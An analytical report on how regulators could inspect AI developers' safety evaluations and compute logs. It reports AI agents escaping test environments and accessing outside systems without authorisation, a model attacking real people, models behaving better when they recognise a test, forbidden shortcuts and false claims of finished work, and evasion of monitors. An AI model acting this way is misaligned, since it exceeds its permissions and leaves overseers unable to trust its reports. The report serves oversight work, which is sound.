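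A developer gets plenty of warning before an evaluation. The AI Office may begin with an informal dialogue and then send a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, it consults the board, and the European Commission adopts a decision that sets a deadline for access. The developer can ask for more time, but the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation.

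This warning undermines the inspection less than it would at a trial site, because the Commission runs its own tests and the developer can't improve the results by tidying its files. FDA inspectors can't repeat a finished trial. A dishonest developer might still give the Commission a version of the model that behaves better than the one its customers use. Access to the hosting infrastructure would help evaluators check for this.

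But an evaluation of the model doesn't show how the developer ran its own tests, or whether it reported all of them. For that, the Commission has to request the records, which the developer then finds, selects and sends. Neither article gives officials a right to enter premises. An information request therefore resembles the FDA's remote assessments and has the same main weakness, which is that it gives the developer time to alter records. The Commission can fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but only if it discovers them.

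### First use of the EU powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received them, on safety, security and copyright.

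The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the EU's new rules for AI products, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91 does not include this option to decline for models, so a developer that ignored one of these requests because of its title would be taking a risk.

Some requests followed serious incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in the summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the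 use of their models.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible difficulty is that many of the Act's duties depend on whether a company has put a model on the European market, while some of the most dangerous tests take place before release. The FDA does not have this gap in ordinary drug trials, because its rules apply while the drug is still experimental.

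The Commission has also threatened stronger measures. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The reported enforcement, however, consists of requests for information, not evaluations or visits. This fits the AI Office's policy. The Commission wrote that informal talks with developers would remain its first choice and that it might use its formal powers where talks were not enough.

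### On-site inspections since August 2026

An amendment to the AI Act gives the AI Office a power much closer to the FDA's. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, but the power has applied since 2 August, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, AI Office officials can enter a company's premises, examine and copy records, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms and files for as long as the inspection requires. They can do all this before opening a formal investigation.

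The visits can be unannounced. The amendment refers to an older product safety regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024), which lists unannounced on-site inspections among the powers of national authorities. The AI Office must tell the authority in the relevant member country before it inspects, but doesn't have to tell the company. It must explain the subject and purpose of the visit during the inspection.

A company might argue that another part of the product safety regulation entitles it to notice of an inspection, but a court would probably reject this. Under that part, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before taking a measure or decision against it, and the amendment extends this right to companies under the AI Office. If the right applied to a decision to inspect, unannounced inspections would be impossible, yet the regulation expressly allows them.

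If a company blocks an inspection, the national authority must help and can call the police. Some countries also require a judge's permission, which the AI Office can get in advance. The judge may check whether the use of force is excessive but not whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day the company refuses. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day.

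The AI Office can also order a company to keep data and documents that the Office may need. European drug regulators similarly forbid trial sites to destroy leftover drugs once they have told the sites about an inspection. Articles 91 and 92 do not provide for orders to keep models.

These powers apply to AI systems, the products that people use, when the same company makes the product and the model it runs on. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. The powers also apply to AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The new powers don't extend to the separate duties on models, which include testing for serious risks, and the amendment left Articles 91 and 92 unchanged.

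The distinction may be hard to maintain during a visit. If inspectors checking a chatbot found that its developer had hidden a failed safety test of the model, the AI Office could argue that it may use the evidence, because the amendment limits the use of such information to the purposes of the AI Act, and the duties on models are part of the Act. The developer could reply that the inspectors had no right to look for the evidence.

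For now, AI developers also have few duties for inspectors to check. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, the AI Office can mainly look for banned uses and failures to label AI-generated content.

Officials are also limited to entering premises in the EU. The largest American developers do most of their research in the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. An inspector in Dublin might find lawyers and sales staff but not the people who tested the model. The AI Office can demand documents about a product wherever the company stores them, but the company again chooses what to send. Mistral, which works mainly in Paris, would be much easier to inspect.

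### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days.

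The law doesn't provide for inspections or require an outside audit. Developers must say to what extent outside evaluators took part in their tests, but they can comply by reporting that none did. They also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

SB 53 does preserve some evidence for a later investigation. If a developer removes trade secrets or security details from a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation and use general investigative powers to demand documents. But the attorney general would usually need a reason to investigate, such as an employee's report.

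New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The department regularly examines banks, so the office will have colleagues who know how to inspect a company's records, but the act doesn't give the office the same right to examine AI developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

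### Proposals in the US Congress

Several federal bills would go further. In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model without taking part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. Officials would get access similar to that in the EU's model evaluations, but before release.

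Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. The EU's daily penalties for a very large developer could be about 20 times as high, as in the earlier example.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and the government could stop a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. It would also override some state laws, which gave them another reason to worry, although Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

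Few people can do an evaluator's work, so if evaluators need licences, a slow licensing office could leave developers with nobody to hire. But a regulator can withdraw a licence from an evaluator who overlooks obvious problems, much as the FDA can disqualify a clinical investigator. Without licences, the regulator would need another way to keep poor evaluators out.

The court test could also make good evaluations less useful. Suppose an evaluator found that a developer had left failed tests out of its safety report. The omission would be a good reason to distrust the report, but it wouldn't prove that a catastrophe was imminent. The FDA can exclude a trial site's data without showing that the drug is dangerous, so it can act much earlier.

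Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Voluntary government testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, tests advanced models for dangers such as helping users carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, does similar work. Neither can force a developer to provide a model. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US center that provide for access to their models before and after release. Later that year, the two agencies jointly tested a new model from each company before its release.

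The developer largely controls the timing, because it decides when the model is ready and when to release it. The developer and the institute agree on the scope of testing and the access testers get, such as whether they can use a version without the usual safeguards. If the institute asks for more time, the developer can refuse and release the model anyway.

When government staff test an AI model, they choose their own questions and see the model's answers, so they don't have to trust the developer's results. This is independent testing, but it isn't an inspection, because staff generally don't enter the developer's offices to check how it ran its own tests or whether it left any out. Developers can also decline the testing. Trial sites could once decline the FDA's remote assessments too, but the FDA could then send an inspector.

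Voluntary testing also has advantages. A developer may share more with technical specialists than with officials who can fine it, and the institutes can begin work on a new danger without waiting for a law. Both advantages depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate, which it is most likely to lose when a test threatens a profitable release.

### Private evaluations and audits

Developers also invite private organisations to test their models. These evaluators usually work under a contract or confidentiality agreement that sets the dates and what they can see and publish. When the nonprofit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's written reasoning and answered a list of questions about training. METR had to rely on those answers, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report.

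An audit could come close to an inspection if the developer let auditors enter its offices, pick records themselves and interview staff without managers present. But the developer could end the arrangement or hire a more lenient auditor next time. Drug sponsors' monitors also work for an interested party, but the FDA can inspect the same trial sites and check the monitors' work.

The EU's voluntary code of practice commits developers of the most advanced models to independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluator. In an evaluation under Article 92, the Commission chooses, and the developer can only object that an expert isn't independent or otherwise qualified.

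The European Commission may have trouble finding experts who count as independent. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The people who know most about testing advanced models have often worked for or with the companies that make them, so a strict reading of this rule could exclude many of these experts.

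## How could inspectors check the way AI developers run their evaluations?

At a clinical trial site, FDA inspectors can compare the patients' original records with the protocol. AI evaluations leave similar documents, which inspectors at a developer's offices could check in much the same way.

### From trial to evaluation

In a typical evaluation, a developer gives its model a set of tasks, often running each task several times. Each attempt, called a run, produces a transcript, the full record of the instructions the model received, what it wrote and what it did. The developer scores the runs and publishes a summary, such as the share of tasks the model solved.

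| In a drug trial | In an AI evaluation | What the inspector wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Test plan | Did staff run the tests they had planned? |
| Batch of the drug | Model version, with its tools and settings | Did they test the version that people use? |
| Patient records | Transcripts and run logs | Do the transcripts support the scores? |
| Primary endpoint | Published score | Does the score follow from all the runs? |
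| Patients who dropped out | Runs that crashed or that staff discarded | How many were there, and why? |
| Adverse events | Harmful things the model did during the test | Did the developer report them? |

This mapping is an inference from how the FDA works, and it doesn't fit perfectly. A drug trial has a sponsor, clinical investigators and monitors, who may catch one another's mistakes, whereas an AI developer often designs, runs, scores and reports a test itself. The developer's interests are also more mixed, because it wants high scores on tests of skill and low scores on tests of danger, so inspectors have to look for errors in both directions. However, if the developer has kept the model version, inspectors can repeat an evaluation, which they can't do with a trial.

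### What developers report now

Published reports leave out much of what an inspector would need. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models against a framework of 23 subsections. A few leading developers, including Anthropic and xAI, reached about 80 percent, but most providers scored below 60 percent. The largest gaps were in safety topics such as deceptive behaviour. The scores measure how well the documents cover the listed topics, so a high score does not show that the reported results are right.

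In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist that would fill some of these gaps. Developers would state when they ran each test and whether they tested earlier versions without reporting the results.

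METR has compared some of Anthropic's published claims with the evidence behind them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR's concerns included the sample size of a survey.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic said AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and said the company might plausibly exceed that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

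This is close to what the FDA calls source data verification. The published statement was true if the figure was 1.97, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to 2 or how unsure the company was. An inspector should therefore check both the numbers and the uncertainty in the report against the internal records.

### A complete list of runs

Inspectors should begin with a list of every evaluation run, including runs that crashed, were stopped early by staff, or tested versions the developer never released. If the developer leaves a run with a bad result off the list, inspectors will not find it, however many of the listed runs they sample.

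A developer can also miss runs by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company reported three cases in July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

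Anthropic had a strong reason to find all the cases because it had already announced that it was looking for them. A developer that wanted to hide some would be harder to catch, but inspectors could compare its list with records that are difficult to alter, such as outside testing firms' invoices and the compute log. If the software numbers runs in sequence, a gap in the numbers shows that someone removed a run.

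Even so, they could not be sure the list was complete. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The researchers consider the top two levels not yet technically feasible.

### Checking one published score

Suppose the inspector has the list and picks one published score from the developer's report.

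An inspector checking an evaluation result needs to know which version of the model produced it. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. If the run log contains a hash of the model's weights, the inspector can compare it with the hash of the model that customers use. The tools, instructions and safeguards have to match too, because the same weights can behave very differently if these change.

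The Decoder reported that Meta had acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for a public leaderboard, and that the ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it. An inspector comparing hashes of the two versions would have found the difference in minutes.

Next, the inspector recomputes the score from the transcripts. Reading the model's own account of what it did isn't enough. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing tests of programming ability, warns that AI agents often claim to have built things they did not, and accepts only evidence from code that the auditor has run. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small set of tests, which it calls very tentative, where Claude Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

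A correct answer can also be worthless if the model looked it up. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) used a scanner to flag transcripts in which a model might have searched for the test or found its answer key. The audit counted a case as confirmed only after a person had checked the original source. Inspectors could likewise use software to scan every transcript and have people judge what it flags.

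Even if every transcript is genuine and every score correct, the published result can mislead. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it completes at least 10 percent of a set of harmful tasks. The developer does 200 runs, and the model succeeds in 30, or 15 percent. Staff then discard 20 of the successes because of supposed technical faults. That leaves 10 successes in 180 runs, or 5.6 percent. An inspector who recomputes the score from the remaining transcripts will get the published figure. To find the problem, the inspector has to count the discarded runs and check whether staff discarded successes more often than failures.

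A developer can get the same effect by repeating a test, without discarding any runs from the published set. If the model's true success rate is 12 percent, a set of 200 runs has about a 16 percent chance of coming out below a 10 percent threshold. A developer that repeats the whole set five times and publishes the lowest result has nearly a 60 percent chance of getting below that threshold.

The best protection against this is a test plan that staff write before they see any results. The plan should state the number of runs, the acceptable reasons for discarding a run, and the result that would count as dangerous. A developer that wants to keep its plan secret can give a regulator a cryptographic hash of it and reveal the plan later, so that anyone can check that it produces the same hash. *Evaluation Cards* asks developers whether they use commitments of this kind.

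A plan only to test the model thoroughly would be useless, because no inspector could show that staff had departed from it. FDA reviewers have the same trouble with vague protocols. A regulator could adapt some existing standards. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions STREAM, which covers what companies should disclose about their evaluations (so far only for chemical and biological weapons), and AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

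### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they released. The paper identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

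Publishing only the best score inflates it, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually one with good luck. If a company tests N equally good versions and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the best score will exceed the true one by about:

- 0.56σ for 2 versions
- 1.54σ for 10 versions
- 2.0σ for 27 versions

Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model in the Arena twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A 17-point lead on the Arena's scale means winning only about 52 percent of direct comparisons, but it can still move a model up several places in the ranking. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

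LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected to much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use them. It pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It estimated that testing 50 versions raises a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new users vote.

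LMArena is right about the margins of error, but a company exploits that error when it picks the best of many scores. The first copy's score had a margin of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. With that much noise, picking the best of 27 identical copies would add about 21 points on average. LMArena's lower estimate is plausible for scores based on more votes, since more votes reduce the noise.

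The paper's larger estimates are less well supported. It reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The gain should grow with the number of versions, so the two figures can't come from the same simulation. As LMArena noted, the size of the gain also depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though they disclosed this.

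Testing many versions isn't wrong in itself, because a company that releases the best of 27 versions has given its customers a better model. LMArena argues that a good test should help companies do this. The score misleads only to the extent that the winner was lucky, or if customers get a different version. A fresh test of the chosen version removes the luck, and LMArena promised something close to this. If a company tests more than ten versions at once, LMArena will mark its score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in after release. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that would keep every score public, including those of private versions.

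For any published score, an inspector could ask how many versions the developer tested and whether it retested the highest-scoring one. Outsiders could detect private versions on a leaderboard by collecting the public comparisons, but tests inside a company leave no such trace, so the inspector needs the full list of runs.

### What to sample

The FDA can visit only about one in a hundred clinical trial sites. There are probably fewer than a dozen developers of the most advanced AI models, so a regulator could visit all of them every year. In February and March 2026, a single nonprofit assessed four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) in one month, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

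Inspectors would still have to choose which models, tests and transcripts to check. The division below is an inference from the FDA's problems with choosing trial sites purely by risk:

| What inspectors choose | By risk | At random |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The most capable ones, including those that only staff use | One of the others |
| Tests | Those that decided whether to release the model, and results close to a threshold | A few of the rest |
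| Transcripts | Discarded runs, and those that software flags | About 300 from each chosen test |

Reading a random sample of transcripts is a good way to find common errors but a poor way to find rare events. If 1 percent of the scores in a test are wrong, a random sample of 300 will include at least one wrong score 95 percent of the time. If the model attacked a real computer in 10 of 50,000 runs, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those runs only about 6 percent of the time. To find such cases, inspectors need software that searches every transcript, or a tip from an employee.

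The developer must not be able to predict which runs the inspectors will sample, but it should be able to check afterwards that they chose fairly. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* picked 20 tasks by hashing each task's name together with a fixed number, called a seed, and sorting the tasks by their hashes. Anyone with the seed can repeat the draw. In an inspection, the developer should hand over the list of runs before the inspectors draw the seed. If it knew the seed earlier, it could work out which transcripts they would read and tidy only those.

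### What a warning could erase

Published work already applies the debate about surprise inspections to AI. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) drew on studies of announced and unannounced inspections, including a study of nursing homes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that unannounced reviews could let evaluators see a company's normal conditions and encourage good practice all year. But it warns that developers may need time to vet visitors and arrange secure access, and that surprise adds little where the evidence is hard to change.

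How hard the evidence is to change depends on what the developer did before the warning. The details in this table are inferences, based on the same reasoning as for trial sites:

| Evidence | What a developer could do after a warning | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Write one that fits the results | A hash lodged with the regulator before the first run |
| Transcripts | Delete or edit the embarrassing ones | Hashes lodged as the runs finish |
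| Reasons for discarding runs | Invent technical faults | Error logs protected in the same way |
| Staff messages about the results | Delete them | An order to preserve them, or copies held elsewhere |
| Staff's recollections | Agree on a story | Very little |
| Old model versions | Delete them, so that nobody can repeat the test | A duty to keep them |

Developers can protect millions of transcripts cheaply by chaining their hashes. If H is the hash function, the developer calculates:

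hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, transcriptₙ)

In a hash chain, each hash is computed from the new transcript and the previous hash, so it depends on all the earlier transcripts. If the developer sends the regulator the latest hash every evening, it can't later alter or remove a transcript without changing every hash that follows. The regulator learns nothing about the transcripts' contents. But the chain doesn't reveal runs that staff never recorded, and it would preserve a transcript that was false from the start.

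Existing software often lacks this kind of protection. *Hearsay* (2026) examined the records kept by software for running AI agents, including whether later tampering would leave a trace. It found gaps, and its follow-up checks did not overturn any of those findings.

If developers deposited hashes of their records every day, a few days' notice of an inspection would mainly help them rehearse interviews and delete messages. If they keep the only copies of their records and can edit them freely, notice could help a dishonest developer a great deal. A regulator that can't make surprise visits should therefore start by requiring developers to keep records in a way that makes later changes detectable.

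Outsiders could also be present all the time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* treats periodic reviews as a substitute for continuous ones where those aren't yet possible. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Staff have little chance to prepare for visitors who are there every day, but those visitors may grow friendly with the people they are checking.

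### Models that recognise a test

Even when an inspection is unannounced, an AI model can work out from a task that it is probably in a test, and may then behave better than usual. A drug, by contrast, has the same effect whether or not anyone is checking the trial. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a check for harmful or disobedient behaviour) in 96 percent of cases.

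A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more informative figure from Anthropic's audit of the same model. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. For three earlier Claude models, the figure was between 32 and 36 percent. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether these choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

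An experiment by peralice suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs on a task designed to elicit one. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence made almost no difference with the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 percent without it and 53 percent with it). This was only one artificial task, but inspectors could easily run the same comparison on a developer's own tests. They could also compare the model's behavior in tests with records of its ordinary use.

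Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think the situation is simulated. So an inspector should object if a developer has discarded such runs as unrealistic.

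The transcripts may also become less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the British institute's post, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, partly because models can do more without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested solved problems that would take the student about six minutes. An inspector can still see what such a model did, but may not be able to tell why.

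### Before or after release

The FDA usually inspects trial sites before it decides on a drug, but an AI regulator could do the same only if developers had to wait for its decision. An inspection before release can keep a dangerous model from the public. But developers often change a model until shortly before release, so inspectors may check a version that nobody will use. The inspectors would also be under pressure to finish quickly.

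After a model's release, the records are complete and inspectors can compare the tests with real use, but many people may already depend on the model. METR's review of the August report assessed the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and it came out on 5 November. Six days later, peralice published the tests of Fable 5.2, a newer model.

Checks that start at a model's release also come too late for some risks, because a developer's own staff may use a model for months before the public can. METR's pilot covered the companies' most capable internal models, and METR designed it to recur at regular intervals, regardless of releases. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after major changes or incidents. They also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

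Inspectors could split the work accordingly. Before release, they could confirm the model version, collect the list of runs and recompute the few scores on which the decision depends. Software can do most of this in days. They could leave the discarded runs, the random samples and the interviews until after release. This split is an inference, and it would work only if the developer had to keep its records and old model versions in the meantime.

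### Objections

Developers have good reasons to keep some records secret. Anthropic says some of the information behind its safety decisions could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. But an inspector can read a record without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements.

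Secrecy becomes a bigger problem when inspectors report what they found. In METR's pilot, companies could remove non-public information from the report and could leave at any point without anyone announcing it. METR says it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, partly to keep good relations with the companies. An inspector with legal powers would not depend on the companies' goodwill. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too.

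Inspectors could also leak the model or give hackers a way in. The risk is serious, but it mostly concerns the weights, which inspectors don't need to copy. Inspectors could pass security checks before anyone schedules a visit, and read the transcripts on the developer's own machines. Vetting them beforehand would also remove one of the main obstacles to unannounced visits.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a surprise review could be expensive if the developer had to pause a large training run. Reading the records of finished tests shouldn't require a pause. As a rough estimate, suppose inspectors check four models a year at each of ten developers, with five tests per model and 300 transcripts per test. Reading those 60,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about six people. Some transcripts are far too long to read in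 ten minutes, but even several times as many people would be fewer than the hundred or so inspectors the FDA has for research.

Finding qualified people may be harder. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong and who own no shares in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues call for accreditation and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. But much of the work described here is counting runs, comparing hashes and recomputing scores, which a good statistician or programmer can learn without having worked for an AI developer. AI can help with the reading, but inspectors would be wise to use a model from a company other than the one they are checking.

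A regulator that inspected ten developers from a large industry would also learn little about how common misconduct is. Even if it found no serious violations, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent. If those ten were the whole industry, the regulator would have inspected every developer and would not need an estimate. It would still have difficulty finding out whether unannounced visits work better, because five developers in each group would be far too few for a fair comparison.

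Cotra's more basic objection to auditing is that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. She would rather have outsiders investigate the risks themselves and produce new evidence. Inspectors can establish that a developer ran a test 200 times and reported all 200 results, but this doesn't make it a good test. The FDA can usually judge from the protocol whether a trial measures something that matters to patients, but for many dangers of AI, researchers have not yet agreed on what to measure.

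## How could inspectors check AI developers' compute logs?

Every training run and test of an AI model uses chips, so a record of what the chips did can reveal work that a developer left out of its reports. Developers assign jobs to chips with scheduling software, which can write a compute log automatically. For each job, the log might list the chips used, the start and end times, the person who launched it, and hashes of the code, data and model.

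Inspectors could use the log to look for:

- undeclared training runs, which would appear as large jobs that match no model the developer has reported
- runs above a legal threshold, such as the 10²⁶ calculations in California's law, once inspectors add up all the jobs that went into one model
- unreported tests, which would appear in the compute log but not in the developer's list of evaluation runs

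A training run can use far more computing than a test. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training often achieves about half of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 56 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), which would occupy 10,000 chips for more than seven months. A test of 200 runs that each use eight chips for an hour takes 1,600 chip-hours. Some tests don't appear as separate jobs. If staff test a model that is already serving customers, their questions may look like ordinary use.

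### Fixing the log in advance

Developers can protect a compute log in the same way as test plans and transcripts, by sending the regulator hashes that expose later changes. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Log entries are short and predictable, so the developer adds a secret random number r to each one before it calculates the hash:

c = H(entry, r)

Without r, the regulator could work out an entry by trying every possibility. The developer reveals both the entry and r when inspectors ask for them.

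The developer can send a single hash that fixes every entry in the log, instead of a separate commitment for each job. To make it, the developer hashes the commitments in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, forming a Merkle tree. If the log has 10,000 entries, inspectors can check any one of them against that hash using about 14 other hashes from the tree, without seeing the remaining entries.

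Commitments preserve false entries as faithfully as true ones, so inspectors also have to compare some entries with other evidence. They should draw these at random after the developer has committed to the log. Suppose 10 of 10,000 logged runs are false and inspectors check 300. Each false run has a 97 percent chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26 percent

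For a 95 percent chance, they would have to check about 2,600 runs.

The number of log entries inspectors need to check depends mainly on the share that are false, rather than on the log's length. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks give a 96 percent chance of catching a developer that misreports 0.1 percent of its records, however many records there are. But if only 10 entries in a log of 10 million are false, inspectors would need to check about 2.6 million to have a similar chance of finding one.

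If inspectors mainly care about large training runs, they can do much better by drawing chip-hours at random instead of jobs, just as financial auditors sample by dollars instead of invoices. A false entry that covers 5 percent of the logged chip-hours has a 5 percent chance of selection at each draw, so 60 draws will find it 95 percent of the time, even if the log has a million other entries. This method would almost never select a small test.

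### Shavit's design

The first detailed plan for checking computing use came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a Google DeepMind model). It has five steps:

1. Built-in software on each chip copies the model weights in its memory at random moments and stores a hash of them.
2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and the weights at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors a hash of this record.
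3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of owners, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to show which training run produced it.
5. Inspectors re-run short pieces of that training run on computers that both sides trust.

Re-running an entire job would cost as much as the original. For a partial re-run, inspectors pick one of the saved sets of weights, feed in the data that came next according to the record, and train until the next save. They compare their weights W′ with the developer's weights W and accept the record if the distance between them is small enough:

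‖W − W′‖ < ε

Inspectors need the tolerance ε because chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation. If the run is divided into 1,000 pieces, re-running ten of them takes about 1 percent of the original computing.

A match shows that the recorded data and settings lead to the recorded weights. It doesn't prove that the chips did this work, because a developer might construct a false record that passes the test. To make this harder, Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what weights the chips will hold at a random moment. This works less well when the model generates its own data during training.

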